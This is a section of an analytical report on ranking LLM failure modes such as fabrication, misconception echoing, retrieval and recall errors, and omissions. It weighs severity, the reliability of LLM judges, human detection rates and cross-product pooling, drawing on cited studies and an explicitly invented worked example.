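| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Recall error ("retrieval" in the paper) | 35.9% |
| Fabrication | 21.6% |
| Amplification | 20.1% |
| Reasoning | 10.7% |
| Format | 7.2% |
| Metacognitive failure | 4.4% |

Metacognition means awareness of what one knows. Wang doesn't link "amplification" to echoing misconceptions when describing the categories, so the 20.1% figure can't be used to estimate how often models repeat false beliefs.

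The mix of error types changed with severity. At severities between 0.5 and 1.0, 71% of errors were recall errors and none were fabrications. Between 1.0 and 2.0, recall errors fell to 47%, and amplification accounted for 29%. At 2.0 and above, only 14% were recall errors and 39% were fabrications. This seems to support fixing fabrication first.

But part of that result comes from the scale itself. Its top two levels are called "minor fabrication" and "major fabrication", so an error can hardly score above 3 unless it is a fabrication. The examples at the bottom, such as a wrong middle name, are recall errors. By these definitions, an invented book title gets a 4 even if the reader only wanted something to read on holiday, while a wrong digit in a drug dose could count as just a wrong detail.

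The definitions probably don't explain the whole pattern. In the run on 4,000 questions, at most about 7% of any model's errors scoring 2.0 or above reached 3.5. If the experts' sample was similar, most of its severe fabrications scored between 2 and 3, where the definitions don't mention invention. Still, raters who know that the top of the scale is for inventions may score other inventions more harshly. A fairer test would define each level only by its consequences for the reader and have different people assign the categories.

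The six categories also don't include a separate one for omissions. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which charts the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets, identifies missing details as an error type that researchers have neglected. Omissions can be severe. In *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026), four recent models translated 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, and LLM judges examined the 1,203 translations that differed most from published ones. The judges found 169 major errors, including 52 cases of omission or cut-off text and 20 of addition or hallucination.

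Grok 4.3 made 48 of the 52 major omissions and 13 of the 20 major additions. The other three models together made 4 major omissions and 7 major additions, so omissions outnumbered additions only because of Grok 4.3. Whether fabrication or omission appears to be the more severe problem can therefore depend on which models a study includes.

### How closely people and LLM judges agree

Wang reports a reliability of 0.85 for the human severity scores, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. That is high, but it describes the average of three people's scores. Averaging cancels some of each person's quirks, and a standard formula relates the reliability R of an average of k raters to the reliability r of one:

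R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the average of three raters' scores has a reliability (R) of 0.85, the reliability of a single rater's scores (r) is about 0.65. A company with one reviewer should expect reliability closer to 0.65.

The LLM judges agreed with each other much less than the people did. Two judges scored 60,568 answers, and their agreement was 0.37 on a measure that penalises large disagreements most and is roughly comparable with r. By the same formula, averaging two such judges gives a reliability of 0.54, and averaging three gives 0.64, about the same as one person. The comparison is approximate because the people and the LLM judges scored different sets of answers.

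LLM judges can also be consistently too harsh. In a pilot with 100 answers, Wang compared them with one expert. The judges flagged every answer the expert considered severe, but they flagged about five times as many answers as the expert did. The reported percentages imply that the judges gave 11 answers a score of 2.5 or more, while the expert gave only two. Two cases are very weak evidence that LLM judges rarely miss severe errors.

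In a larger check, the expert reviewed 340 answers that the judges had scored 2.0. The expert agreed with 48% of these scores, found 18.5% debatable and considered 33.5% far too harsh. Some answers had lost points for using "emperor" where the reference answer had "king", or for rounding a number differently. Others were correct but wordy, with many qualifications.

Wang argues that this harshness doesn't affect the ranking of models because it isn't specific to any of them. The share of overly harsh scores ranged from 15% to 55% across models, but the check covered only 20 answers per model, too few to tell whether the models really differed or the range arose by chance. The harshness affected wordy answers most, so a model with a wordy style could well look worse than it is.

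Some results also suggest larger scoring problems. In the run on 4,000 questions, Phi-3.5-mini, one of the smallest models, had an error rate of 28.5%, while DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the largest, had 58.7%, which is hard to believe. The second judge had failed on nearly all of Phi-3.5-mini's answers, so only 95 had two scores. On the full set of questions, Phi-3.5-mini's error rate rose to 49.7%.

The tail slopes also depend on fine distinctions in severity that the human rater in the pilot could not reliably make. The rater could reliably distinguish only six of the scale's nine levels. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the resulting ranking of models by tail slope had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original ranking.

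### Whether LLMs put errors in the same order as people

A team may not need exact scores from an LLM judge if it ranks kinds of error in the right order. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, tested this with Chinese descriptions of photographs. They changed one character in each correct description to create an error in a person's age or gender, or in the type or colour of their clothes, such as changing a yellow shirt to purple.

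Twenty-five university students rated the quality of these descriptions from 0 to 100, without knowing that each contained an error. In half the trials they saw the photograph, and in the other half they saw the correct description instead. The researchers then gave the same tasks to four language models, two of which could only read text. These are the average ratings with the photograph, as estimated by the study's statistical model, where a lower number means a worse error:

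| Error | Students | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Colour of clothes | 33 | 48 | 29 |
| Age | 53 | 46 | 39 |
| Type of clothes | 53 | 59 | 35 |

The students considered a wrong colour much worse than a wrong age. GPT-4o rated the two about the same, as did both text-only models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, came closest to the students' order, but its ratings differed less between kinds of error, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. A team using Doubao's ratings could therefore rank the errors sensibly but still give them the wrong weights.

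Sun and colleagues suggest that the models had learned social norms about gender but lacked the human brain's special processing of colour, though their experiment didn't test this explanation. People don't always rank the errors in the same order either. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, they judged colour errors the worst and age errors the mildest.

The task setup affected the models' ratings more than the students'. GPT-4o rated descriptions about 30 points higher when given a correct description for comparison than when given the photograph, while the students' ratings changed by only a few points. A threshold such as "below 50 is severe" would therefore select very different errors in the two versions of the test.

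When the models had a correct description to compare with, their ratings correlated with the students' at 0.72 to 0.78. With photographs, the correlations for GPT-4o and Doubao were 0.60 and 0.68. This is a good reason to give an LLM judge a reference answer whenever one exists. But the main test used only eight photographs, and the ratings measured the quality of a description, not the consequences of relying on it.

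### Tests with newer judges

Later tests give mixed results. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, LLM judges scored answers from 0 to 3. Their agreement with people was 0.79 to 0.83, close to the agreement between two people, but it fell to 0.38 to 0.52 on the finer task of classifying each answer by type. Riddles have short answers that a judge can compare with a known solution, so they are probably easier to score than a long reply about tax law.

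Translation is harder because the judge has to find the errors before grading them. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four language models with professional annotators. They used a measure that is 0 if two annotators never mark overlapping text as an error of the same severity and 1 if they always do:

| Severity | Two people | A language model and a person |
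|---|---|---|
| Major, 2023 translations | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor, 2023 translations | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Major, 2025 translations | 0.32 | 0.21–0.22 |
| Minor, 2025 translations | 0.23 | 0.12–0.16 |

People agreed poorly with each other, and the models agreed with people even less, especially on minor errors. All four models were well behind the strongest available when the study appeared in October 2026. Better judges may already exist, but a better model can't fix the disagreement between people.

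The models also did not apply an explicit rule about severity. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Raters were instructed to score a translation in the wrong variety as zero, and people did, but the models gave these translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate. A company with its own severity rules should plant a few known violations to check whether its judge applies the rules.

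Metzger and colleagues had three LLM judges sort 300 Pali translations into valid translations, minor errors and major errors, and used the majority verdict. The panel's agreement with one of the researchers, who has training in Pali, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement rose to 0.65 when the only question was whether a translation contained a major error. The panel never classified a major error as a valid translation or the reverse.

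Merging classes doesn't always help as much. When the question was whether a translation contained any error, agreement was only 0.50, because the panel missed about half of the errors, mostly minor ones. Where the boundary falls matters as well as the number of classes. Metzger's boundary for a major error depended on whether a reader would be materially misled, which may be easier to judge than whether a phrase is slightly off. But the result rests on one person's labels and only 15 major errors, of which the panel found 10.

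### Why more judges don't solve the problem

A natural response to unreliable judges is to use more of them, but language models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. They estimate that these ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same result:

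10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

By this formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The most accurate judges, including those from different companies, shared even more of their errors. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored these shared errors.

In *CulturalRiddles*, both judges accepted the same 9% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. Individual judges rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. Shared mistakes also limit the reliability formula, because two judges who make the same mistake agree and so appear reliable.

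### A few classes, with people checking the result

This evidence supports sorting errors into two or three severity classes and having people check the serious ones, but not ranking failures by small differences in an average score. The example of the imaginary legal research tool shows why these checks matter.

Suppose an LLM judge correctly marks all 20 fabrications in 10,000 answers as severe, but also marks 10% of the other errors as severe. It would wrongly mark 80 recall errors, 30 document retrieval errors and 6 echoed misconceptions. A chart of severe errors would then put recall errors first, although none of them are severe. Even if the judge wrongly marked only 2.5% of recall errors, the chart would show as many recall errors as fabrications. In Wang's pilot, the judges gave a score of 3 or more to about 7% of the answers that the expert had scored below 3.

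A lawyer could read all 136 flagged answers in a few days and remove the false alarms. The team should also have someone read a random sample of the answers that the judge didn't flag, since otherwise no one would check for errors the judge missed.

The lawyer should grade each answer before seeing the judge's grade. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to reproduce social science results, people checked severity labels that software had already assigned. They approved 86% and called none wrong. But where two people checked the same label, they gave the same verdict only 67% of the time, and their agreement beyond chance was just 0.16. They differed mainly because one of them chose "unsure" more often. The high approval rate may therefore show how willing people are to accept a label that looks reasonable.

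Independent grading can change the results considerably. In a small check for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a machine graded seven facts as critical, and a clinician kept that grade for only three.

A second human reviewer is most useful on answers where LLM judges disagree. When the two judges in *CulturalRiddles* disagreed about whether an answer was right, people gave different scores to 39% of the answers, about five times the rate when the judges agreed. Answers on which the judges agree still need occasional checks because the judges make some of the same mistakes.

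### Comparing severity scores with recorded losses

Agreement between raters can't show that their scores reflect harm. Three raters might all give an invented book title a 4 and a wrong dose a 1.5, and their reliability would be perfect. Checking whether the scores are right requires comparing them with the harm that errors actually caused, which none of these studies did.

The customer-service agent that issues refunds would be a good place to start, because its mistakes can be measured in dollars. A company could take a random sample of past refunds and calculate what each customer should have received. Reviewers who can't see the amounts would then sort the mistakes into severity classes. If major errors cost $200 on average and minor ones $10, a major error should count 20 times as much as a minor one. If the averages were about equal, the classes would be useless for ranking refund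 errors by financial loss.

Recalculating every refund in the sample would also catch mistakes that a study of customer complaints would miss. The sample would have to be large, since a few huge refunds could dominate an average. The resulting weights would apply only to refunds. A legal research company would have to ask lawyers what happened after they relied on a wrong answer, and many would have good reasons not to say.

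## How likely each kind of error is to be caught

A team has to estimate what share of each kind of error someone will catch in time, even if it knows exactly how much harm each error does. In the worked example, lawyers miss 10% of fabrications and 70% of echoed misconceptions. In an FMEA, the team makes the same estimate as a detection rating, where 10 is the hardest to catch.

The chance of catching a wrong sentence depends on who reads it, how much time they have and what tools they use, so there is no fixed miss rate. A factory, by contrast, can run 100 machine parts with known cracks through a scanner and count the ones it misses, and the result should still hold next week.

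An error that people often miss can also be easy for a program to catch. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* used 100 reports with 64 errors, including some that put a finding on the wrong side of the body. The language model DeepSeek-R1 caught 94% of these side errors, while two junior radiologists caught 39% and 28%. But the model's overall detection rate wasn't significantly better than the radiologists', so its advantage applied only to some kinds of error.

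Experienced reviewers are also more likely to catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly and very experienced readers 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust in the system. A language model that is usually right may build similar trust, which would make its remaining errors harder to catch.

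### Three points of detection

A team can catch an error in tests before release, with automatic checks while the product is in use, or through the person who relies on the answer. Tests before release lead to repairs, so their effect should be counted in the released product's error rate. A team that also includes this effect when estimating the share of errors that go uncaught counts it twice.

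The share of errors that go uncaught is the share that software misses multiplied by the share of those that reviewers also miss. If software misses 40% of fabrications and lawyers miss 25% of the ones that get past it, 10% go uncaught. The 25% must be measured on errors that the software missed, since these may be harder to catch than average. Lawyers may also read an answer less carefully when they know that software has checked it.

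Automatic checks have to catch errors in time. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between judging a finished answer, detecting a failure under way and warning before it begins. It covers only one kind of failure, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its length limit. A rule that flagged answers at the length limit identified failed answers almost perfectly, but only once they had finished, so it could never give a warning.

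De Negri and colleagues also trained monitors that read a model's internal activity as it writes, and set them to raise a false alarm on at most about 5% of healthy answers. For two of the three models, the first alarm usually came before the repetition started, typically by 137 to 232 tokens (words or parts of words). For the third, it usually came after. Monitors with equally good scores on finished answers differed greatly in how well they warned of repetition.

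These results don't show that a monitor could warn of an invented court case in advance. The difference between warning in advance and detecting an error afterwards still matters for other failures, because how early a monitor must catch an error depends on the product. A legal research tool can check a complete draft before showing it to the lawyer, so detecting a fabrication after the model writes it is soon enough. With an agent that issues refunds, the monitor has to catch the error before the agent sends the money.

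### How often professionals notice wrong answers

Doctors have taken part in more of these experiments than lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, points out that research on legal AI measures how often tools fail but not how likely people are to catch the failures.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors given the errors had the right top diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

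If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered the doctors' scores on those cases by about 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

Other studies are more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six doctors edited AI drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five doctors removed the false description, and the least experienced left it in. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of answers from AMIE, Google's medical model. The study concludes that cardiologists usually identify such hallucinations, but the 6.5% figure doesn't account for any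 they overlooked.

Editing also leaves some errors behind. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, junior doctors edited summaries of hospital stays drafted by AI or by physicians. Senior doctors judged that the edited AI drafts contained slightly more invented or confused details, though most were minor.

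*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people do when they miss errors. The researchers gave 77 people, mostly students, three kinds of task with 15 minutes for each. Participants could check the model's false claims against their own knowledge, a supplied article or a web search. In the trip-planning task, people who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who kept few copied and pasted one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.

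Some participants hesitated, questioned the model and then accepted its wrong answer. The researchers had told the model to defend its errors, so their result may overstate the problem. The cardiologists found that AMIE corrected itself when asked. But asking the same model a follow-up question is a weaker check than consulting an outside source.

A product's design can make checking more likely. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to wrong answers. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Cited sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier, whereas explanations without sources could increase it. Adding a disclaimer therefore doesn't by itself justify lowering a detection rating.

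### Invented citations

An invented court case should be the easiest of these errors to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free website where anyone can look up a citation. Developers can use a related service to check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million records.

Courts keep receiving filings that cite invented cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about filings with AI-generated falsehoods. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training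 courses.

The number of cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. He also thinks hallucinations are not a major problem overall.

Delays in recording cases may explain part of the decline. The quarterly figures include 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin has therefore probably added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for the latest quarters could grow in the same way.

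The database can't provide a miss rate because it covers only falsehoods that a court noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many others lawyers caught before filing. It does show that people sometimes skip a check even when it is free and quick. For a ranking, an error counts as caught only if someone finds it before it does harm, and the fabrications in the database were often found only after the filing had wasted the court's time or led to sanctions.

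Researchers have the same problem with references in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that references matching no known work increased after language models came into use, and attributes the increase to invented references. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 86.7% of respondents said they verified citations, yet 41.5% admitted to risky practices, which the study suggests means that respondents overstated how careful they were. Many of the 1,503 people in the United States surveyed for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) said they check AI output, but they may have overstated their care too.

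Fabrications may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February opinion in which a US appeals court observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. Checking that a case exists won't catch a false quotation attributed to it.

### Misconceptions, wrong documents and recall errors

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Readers may doubt an answer when it seems implausible, contradicts itself or conflicts with what they already know. A reader who shares a misconception that the model echoes has none of these reasons to doubt it, and so may never make even a simple check. This is a strong argument for a high detection rating, but it rests on an inference about how doubt arises rather than a measured miss rate.

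A document retrieval error can survive a careful check. If the search finds an overturned case and the model summarises it accurately, the answer will match the case when a lawyer compares them, and it will pass any program that checks answers only against the retrieved documents. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A citator, which tracks whether later courts have overturned a case, can catch this error, but commercial citators require a paid subscription.

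Recall errors are usually easy to catch by looking up the fact, but a wrong date looks just like a right one, so readers have little reason to check. If the date hardly matters, it also makes sense for a lawyer not to spend time checking it.

### Omissions

Williams argues that reviewers can't reliably find what an AI-written document leaves out, because nothing in the text shows that something is missing. A lawyer who wants to know whether the tool missed an important precedent has to repeat the research.

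Automatic checks have similar trouble with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested LLM judges on about 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one clean note and one containing a single planted error. The judge also had the consultation transcript. When the error was an added or altered fact, eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note below the clean one in 79–94% of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50–63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

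Rewording the instructions or combining several judges' votes didn't solve the problem. Results improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A system that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean notes. A single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three commercial products, found that the single prompt caught 58.9% of the most critical omissions. Both methods needed new thresholds before they could work on real notes from those products.

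If one note in ten has an omission, then in 1,000 notes the single prompt would correctly flag about 37 of the 100 with omissions, miss the other 63, and wrongly flag about 56 notes that have none. A doctor would therefore find nothing missing in most of the flagged notes. The prompt does better than an ordinary LLM judge, but not nearly well enough to justify giving omissions a low detection rating.

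Some omissions may not matter. In the study of emergency discharge notes, an audit found six omissions in the AI drafts. When six doctors wrote notes for the same patients by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. According to the study, this suggests that the missing details were not critical. However, doctors can also overlook important details.

### Whether detection belongs in the ranking

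Detection belongs in the ranking because an error does little harm if someone catches it in time. Leaving it out means assuming that nobody catches any errors. In the worked example, fabrication would then do 20,000 units of harm, and misconception echoing and document retrieval error would do 6,000 each. A team that relied on those figures would ignore the checking that lawyers already do.

One objection is that a good detection rating gives developers an excuse to leave the cause in place. The model keeps inventing cases, so the harm returns whenever a check fails or a new group of users doesn't check. Williams similarly criticises court rules for passing responsibility for evaluating AI to the people least able to do it.

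Checking also takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study which found that doctors may spend more time editing an AI-drafted reply to a patient than they would need to write one themselves.

If a lawyer spends one minute per answer looking up citations, and five minutes counts as one unit of harm, checking adds 2,000 units per 10,000 answers. This equals the harm from the fabrications that lawyers still miss. The total is 4,000 units, almost as much as misconception echoing. Some of the checking time also helps catch other errors, so not all of it should count toward the harm from fabrication.

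Software can make checking much cheaper. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an older test in which GPT-4 caught 82.7% of planted errors in radiology reports, taking 3.5 seconds and costing $0.03 per report. Senior radiologists caught 89.3%. The fastest human reader took 25.1 seconds and cost $0.42 per report.

The most practical objection is that the uncaught share is often a guess, and the ranking can depend on it. The worked example puts the share at 10% for fabrications, but if most lawyers don't look up citations, it could be 60%:

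| Share of fabrications uncaught | Expected harm from fabrication | Rank by expected harm | Harm a citation checker removes per week of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,000 | Third | 800 |
| 0.12 | 2,400 | Tied for second | 960 |
| 0.21 | 4,200 | Tied for first | 1,680 |
| 0.60 | 12,000 | First | 4,800 |

Fabrication moves from third place to first once lawyers miss more than 21% of invented cases. If they miss 60%, it does more harm than the other three failures combined. The RPN is just as sensitive to the miss rate. On the team's scale, a 60% miss rate would raise fabrication's detection rating from 3 to 7 or 8 and its RPN from 108 to at least 252, moving it from last place to first. Ranking by severity or by frequency avoids this sensitivity only because it ignores detection.

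The order of repairs is more stable. The citation checker removes more harm per week than any other repair as long as lawyers miss more than 5% of fabrications, so the team can build it without settling the dispute. The checker catches invented cases before they reach lawyers, but it doesn't stop the model from producing them.

An estimate of harm should therefore include detection, but only as a measured share of errors that go uncaught. Without a measurement, the team should calculate the ranking twice, using a low and a high value for that share. For the most severe failures, it should also calculate the ranking as if readers catch nothing, because readers are the check it controls least.

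A rough test would be enough to tell whether lawyers miss 10% or 60% of invented citations. The team could plant 20 in realistic assignments, give the assignments to lawyers with a normal deadline and count how many remain in the finished work. About 2 should remain at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one. Lawyers who know they are in a study will probably check more carefully than usual, so the true rate is likely to be higher than the measured one.

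## Whether one ranking can serve several deployments

Lawyers catch nine in ten fabrications in the worked example. Users of a consumer chatbot would probably catch far fewer, and nobody checks a refund agent's decision before it pays the customer. A company that builds all three products on one language model could keep one list of failures for the model or one for each product.

The argument for a single list is that every product inherits the model's faults. If the model often makes things up, retraining it once helps all three products, whereas separate teams might spend months patching the same fault in different ways. The argument for separate lists is that harm depends on how the model is used, so the worst failure can differ between products.

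### One model in three products

Suppose the company has estimated expected harm for each product. Each cell in this table is the number of errors per 10,000 answers multiplied by the share that go uncaught and the average loss. The figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Failure mode | Chatbot without search | Legal research tool | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 200 × 0.8 × 40 = 6,400 | 20 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2,000 | 10 × 1 × 100 = 1,000 |
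| Misconception echoing | 100 × 0.9 × 60 = 5,400 | 60 × 0.7 × 100 = 4,200 | 40 × 1 × 50 = 2,000 |
| Document retrieval error | None | 300 × 0.4 × 20 = 2,400 | 200 × 1 × 30 = 6,000 |
| Recall error | 900 × 0.8 × 1 = 720 | 800 × 0.5 × 1 = 400 | 300 × 1 × 1 = 300 |

The failure to fix first differs by product. For the chatbot it is fabrication, which is fairly common and which users rarely notice. For the legal tool it is misconception echoing, and for the refund agent it is document retrieval error, because every outdated policy the agent retrieves results in a wrong payment.

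Ranking by severity also puts different failures first in different products, with misconception echoing first in the chatbot and fabrication first in the other two. Only ranking by frequency puts the same failure first in all three, but that failure is recall errors, which do the least harm in each product.

### Pooling the products by traffic

The company could still make one list by weighting each product by its share of traffic. If the chatbot gives 70% of all answers, the legal tool 10% and the refund agent 20%, the harm from fabrication per 10,000 answers is

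0.7 × 6,400 + 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 4,880

The same calculation gives 4,600 for misconception echoing, 1,440 for document retrieval error and 604 for recall error. Fabrication has the highest total, although it ranks third in two of the three products. The chatbot accounts for 92% of fabrication's total.

That lead depends on how many answers each product gives. If the chatbot's share fell below about 58%, and the refund agent still gave twice as many answers as the legal tool, misconception echoing would come first, even though the model would be no better or worse than before.

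The company has to calculate harm for each product before averaging. Averaging the error rates, uncaught shares and losses separately would put the harm from fabrication at 144 × 0.77 × 148, or about 16,400 units, more than three times the correct figure. That calculation combines the chatbot's high fabrication rate with the legal tool's high losses, although no product has both.

Even a correct average can hide a serious problem in a small product. Document retrieval errors cause 65% of the refund agent's harm but rank third in the pooled list. Fabrication in the legal tool can make a client lose a case, but it contributes only 200 of the 4,880 units.

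Someone who wants to minimise total harm could defend this because a problem that affects few people should count for less. That follows from adding up the harm, but a client who loses a case gains nothing from the chatbot's better answers to other people.

### A severity floor for each deployment

The company can meet this objection and still keep the pooled list by adding a severity floor, a minimum standard that every deployment must meet on its worst errors, whatever its share of traffic. For example, it could require that errors doing 1,000 or more units of harm get through at most once per 10,000 answers in any product.

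By the averages in the table, only fabrication in the legal tool breaks this rule, with two uncaught errors per 10,000 answers. The citation checker would catch 80% of those, leaving 0.4 per 10,000, so the company would build the checker first and then return to the pooled list.

The floor should apply to individual outcomes as well as averages, since the refund agent's average could hide an occasional payment a thousand times too large. The company should also set one threshold for all its products. If each product team chose its own, every team would have a reason to set it low enough to put its own failures first.

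### Weak subjects differ between models

ERRORQUAKE, the severity benchmark for open-weight models, gives a company little reason to borrow a ranking of subjects from another model. Wang ordered eight subjects by tail slope for each of 21 models. The models' orders had a concordance of 0.108, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical orders. This is equivalent to an average correlation of only about 0.06 between two models. Finance and biology had the heaviest tails on average and law had the lightest, contrary to Wang's expectation.

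Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because the tail slope is an unreliable statistic and each subject had only 1,250 questions. The result is still a good reason for a company to test its own model on its own subjects.

### Legal tools with different faults

Products for the same kind of reader can also need different repairs. Magesh and colleagues compared the wrong answers from three legal research tools with the documents each tool had found, and inferred the likely causes:

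| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Some answers had several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%. On these figures, Lexis+ AI most needed better search, while Westlaw's tool needed a model that read its sources more accurately. The tools rarely agreed with a user's mistake. This is consistent with the imaginary legal tool, in which misconception echoing makes up only 5% of errors but ranks first because lawyers seldom catch it.

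The products in that study date from 2024, which is why LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports a test in which AI tools matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy in legal research.

Newer tests still find large differences between products. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw's and Lexis's tools for comparing state laws on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws, but 69% of its "yes" answers were right. Westlaw's ranking should therefore start with misread statutes, and Lexis's with omissions.

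The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled, was incomplete. When Afane and colleagues checked 181 apparent false positives from STARA, a research tool developed at Stanford, 135 were real laws that the government lawyers had missed. The commercial tools were probably a little more accurate than their scores indicate, but in a small check only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives were correct, which suggests that its corrected score would still be low.

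Changing one component can also change the errors of an otherwise identical product. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, combined four models with two search methods, one that matches keywords and one that matches meaning. These are the shares of answers about the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, that contained a faulty claim:

| Model and search method | Any unsupported or contradicted claim | A contradicted claim |
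|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keywords | 20.1% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5, meaning | 36.2% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4, keywords | 30.9% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4, meaning | 20.1% | 11.4% |

With GPT-5, searching by meaning produced more faulty answers than searching by keyword, but fewer that contradicted the evidence, which is the more serious fault. With GPT-4, searching by meaning did better on both measures. On 71 other GDPR questions from an outside legal expert, the first GPT-5 result reversed, with faulty answers in 18.3% of cases when searching by meaning and 22.5% when searching by keyword. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the combination of model and search method matters than that either method is better.

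The type of user also affects error rates, but not in the same direction for every model. On questions about a national civil code, with keyword search, the small model Llama 3.1 8B made unsupported claims in 26% of answers to expert-style questions and 80% of answers to questions typical of ordinary citizens. For GPT-5, the figures were 12% and 3%. Das and colleagues used questions written to represent each group, only 35 of them for citizens, so results might differ with real users.

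People who represent themselves in court probably need a different ranking from lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that they often describe their problems through popular misconceptions about the law, and that a model accepting a mistaken legal premise is the most concerning outcome and probably the most likely. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but the outside expert's GDPR questions provide some support. GPT-5 with keyword search made unsupported claims in 30.8% of its answers to the 26 questions with a false premise, about twice its rate on general questions.

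### News and election answers

Poor sourcing is another common fault in news answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. Some 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading citations, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. A team that counted only false statements would miss sourcing problems, the most common fault.

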